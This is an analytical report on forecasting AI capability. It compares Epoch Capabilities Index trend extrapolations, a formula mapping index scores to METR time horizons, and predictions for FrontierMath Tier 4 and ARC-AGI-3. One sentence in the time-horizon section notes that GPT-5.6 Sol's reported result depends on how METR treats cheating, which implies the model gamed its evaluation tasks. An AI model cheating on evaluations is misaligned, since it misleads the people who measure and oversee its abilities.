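Ho and colleagues' formula did not use the models' release dates, yet the ability it estimated for the best models rose almost linearly with time. They estimated a rate of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units. Extending that trend gave an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028, or an index score of about 192.

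That date is still two years away, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 allows an interim check. The table compares it with four extrapolations. The first three start from the record score on the date shown. The last is a trend line that Epoch AI fitted to data downloaded on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra.

| Start | Rate (points a year) | Forecast for Astra | Miss | Miss if no change |
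|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (127.6) | 8 | 147 | 19 too low | 38 too low |
| August 2025 (150) | 13 | 164 | 2 too low | 16 too low |
| November 2025 (154) | 15 | 166 | almost none | 12 too low |
| September 2026 trend | 14 | 165.3 | 0.7 too low | 3.5 too low |

The rates of 8 and 15 points a year come from a later analysis, in which Epoch AI compared progress before and after April 2024. The 15-point rate was estimated from data up to late 2025, so its accuracy for Astra is evidence that the trend continued. The paper's 13-point rate also did well, over a lead time of 13 months.

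The September trend is a weaker test than its small error suggests. Its 90% interval for 3 September ran from 162.0 to 170.8, a span of more than seven months of progress. The interval contained the previous record in Epoch's data, 162.5, so a forecast of no change would also have fallen inside it.

A forecaster who missed the change in trend and extended the 8-point rate from April 2024 would have expected a score of 147 in September 2026, but o3 reached that level in April 2025. Epoch identified the acceleration only afterwards. The Rosetta Stone paper used data up to November 2025, about 19 months after its estimated date for the break.

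The paper also tested how soon its method could detect such a change. In simulated data, the method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the rate had not changed. In the real data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The researchers had set their threshold at 2, so they would not have reported this acceleration even with all the data.

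Ho and colleagues' backtest had a similar result. A straight line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date because OpenAI was about to release its first reasoning models, and every later model in their data that set a record was a reasoning model. This made the backtest harder than one with a randomly chosen starting date.

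Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

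Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the first three measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts at each task there and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

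The winning forecast in this backtest used information that a forecaster in mid-2024 lacked. It required knowing that reasoning models would form a separate group and having enough of them to fit a line. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the test is good evidence of an acceleration but does not establish its exact rate. Epoch adds that the three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, and that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

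### The index in November 2026

The September trend line gives 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts the latest record at 174. If the scales are the same, progress is about five months ahead of the trend, at the upper edge of the interval.

The scales probably differ, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the organization changed to a Bayesian method on 4 November. Globaia gives the first GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126.2 in Epoch's September data. If the new method lowered GPT-4's score by about 4 points, it could explain much of the 6-point gap between the new record and the forecast.

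The change also complicates the Manifold market on the highest ECI score in 2026. The market uses whichever official scores Epoch reports at the end of the year, unless the person resolving it decides that the scores' meaning has changed. In March, traders gave the range from 170 to 175 the highest probability, 29%, and their median was about 172. Adding 15 points a year to the record at the time gives 171, so the traders expected little change in the trend.

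A high index score does not mean that a model can do a particular job. In November, Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

### From the index to METR's time horizon

An index score of 166 tells a reader little about what a model can do. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes, leaving the scale unattached to anything outside the benchmarks makes it possible to combine many of them, but makes the result harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for a relationship between ability and METR's time horizon:

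time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C_m − 4.58)

They fitted it to a random 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Because the split was random rather than by date, the test did not show how well the fit would predict later models from earlier ones.

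Models released after the paper's data ended provide a stricter test of the formula. The next table compares the formula's results for these models, based on index scores converted to the paper's units, with METR's measurements. The measurement for Astra comes from the press report of METR's November findings.

| Model | ECI score | Time horizon from the formula | Reported time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
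| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5.0 h | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.5 h | about 12 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 17 h | 11 h to over 270 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 36 h | about a working week |

The formula's predictions were close for GPT-5.2 and Astra. Its prediction for Opus 4.6 was too low by a factor of 1.8, though still inside METR's wide interval. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR treats cheating. These forecasts are conditional because they require the new model's index score. METR also changed its tasks after Ho's team fitted the formula. Even so, the 2025 formula gave roughly the right horizon for a model released in September 2026, when time horizons were more than ten times as long as GPT-5's.

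Extending both the trend and the formula gives much less certain results. Ho and colleagues convert their projection for October 2028 to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting an ability of 4.4 into the published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 continuous weeks or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Neither figure matches 17 weeks, so anyone scoring the forecast in 2028 will first need to find out how the team calculated it.

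In February 2026, an independent forecaster used a similar method to predict METR's results for two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to the index, re-estimated the models' abilities, and related ability to the horizons of eight models from 2025. Few scores were available for the new models, and only one benchmark had scores for both.

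The forecaster's followers on Twitter guessed an average of 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6. The estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was close to their average, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above it because that model had done very well on ARC-AGI-2, which the fit treated as the hardest benchmark. The forecaster suspected that developers had published their most flattering results and, rather than use these estimates, guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

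Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published its scores on a long list of benchmarks. Its results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, look harder. When the forecaster repeated the fit, GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had new scores. The new estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours.

METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so the guess of 8.7 hours was too low by a factor of 1.4. The forecaster was right to suspect selective reporting but lowered the estimate too much. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a four-month doubling time gave 7.1 hours, so using benchmark scores and the forecaster's judgment was only slightly more accurate than extending the simple trend.

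The forecaster clearly made the first estimates before METR published its result, because they ended the post by looking forward to it. They revised the estimates on 20 February, the same month that METR published its first figure for Opus 4.6. It is therefore less certain that the revised estimates came before METR's figure, although the forecaster still called them predictions.

### Judging ability from questions that models already solve

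*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts how well it will do on harder ones, which would help when all the leading models score close to 100%. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next.

For each prediction, the researchers called a question saturated if the three strongest models in the older group had all answered it correctly. A language model then compared pairs of transcripts, which record the steps a model took to reach its answer. The researchers gave it only correct solutions to saturated questions, so it could not rely on counting mistakes. They used the comparisons to predict the models' ability on the remaining questions, and measured that ability separately with item response theory.

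On 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed each new model had the average ability of the older group. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units of ability instead of 1.2. The method was most accurate in programming, where it reduced the squared error from 2.14 to 0.14. It also beat the baseline for all six closed models that the researchers tested on programming, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

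The method failed on mathematics in early 2025, when the new models included the first large group of reasoning models. The squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The method underestimated every reasoning model, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In a simple item response model with a slope of 1, a typical miss of 2.5 units would mean predicting 8% success on questions that the reasoning model gets right half the time.

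The researchers checked whether the long written reasoning had made the judge less accurate. Removing it reduced the squared error only to 3.37, so the relationship between a model's solutions and its ability had most likely changed. The method also failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested in science and mathematics, so its problems were not limited to reasoning models.

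These results come from a backtest on existing models. The forecasts also depend on having access to the new model, because the judge needs its transcripts. A tester could use the method to estimate how a new model would do on harder problems that nobody has written yet, but could not have used it in 2024 to predict that reasoning models were coming.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the collection and contains research-level math problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

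The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected a large share of the problems in 2026 (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). The errors probably lowered the highest achievable score on the original version, as faulty tests may have done on SWE-bench Verified. A forecast of 98% on the original version might therefore have been too high even if the forecaster was right about the models' abilities.

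The final ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the standard setup of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. OpenAI reports 99.9%, using a setup with features it designed to manage the model's context (the text the model can see at one time). A forecaster who did not specify the setup could be off by 37 points for that reason alone.

Few people seem to have published numerical forecasts for either test before the scores jumped. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast a best score of 14% on another hard benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, which consists of difficult programming contest problems. The actual best score was 33%. The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, which METR has yet to measure.

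The index offers a way to estimate what a forecaster could have known. In figures Epoch AI published to help readers interpret the index, one version of GPT-5 nano has an ECI score of 138.8 and solves 8% of the original FrontierMath problems, which are easier than Tier 4. A version of GPT-5 mini scores 142.0 and solves 19%. Between these two models, the log-odds of success rise by about 0.31 per index point.

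In July 2025, the record on the index was 147.5. At 15 points a year, it would reach 165 by September 2026. If Tier 4 had the same slope as the easier problems, a starting score of 5% would rise to about 93%, close to Astra's 97.6%. With a slope one-third lower, the forecast would be 67%. So a forecaster using the index could have expected a very large rise on Tier 4 within 14 months. However, this calculation uses only two models, and both came out a month after the test.

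The same slope would have failed on ARC-AGI-3. The record on the index rose by about 7.5 points between March and September 2026, which would have taken a score of 0.5% to only 5%. The actual rise to 62.7% implies a slope about two and a half times as steep. So close to the floor, a score gives a forecaster almost no information about the slope, which matters a great deal here:

| Slope (log-odds per index point) | Points needed to go from 0.5% to 50% | Time at 15 points a year |
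|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53 | 3.5 years |
| 0.31 | 17 | 14 months |
| 0.78 | 7 | 5 months |

A forecaster in March 2026 who used the slope from FrontierMath would have expected ARC-AGI-3 scores to reach 50% in about May 2027, at least eight months too late. That error is much smaller than one would guess from the gap between 5% and 62.7%. The panel's error on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard also looks smaller when measured in time. If that benchmark is about as steep as FrontierMath, going from 14% to 33% takes 3.5 index points, or about three months of progress.

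The fitted index was unlikely to provide better warning. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores are on the flat part of the sigmoid. Epoch's list of outside benchmarks includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3, so the index apparently had no estimate for ARC-AGI-3.
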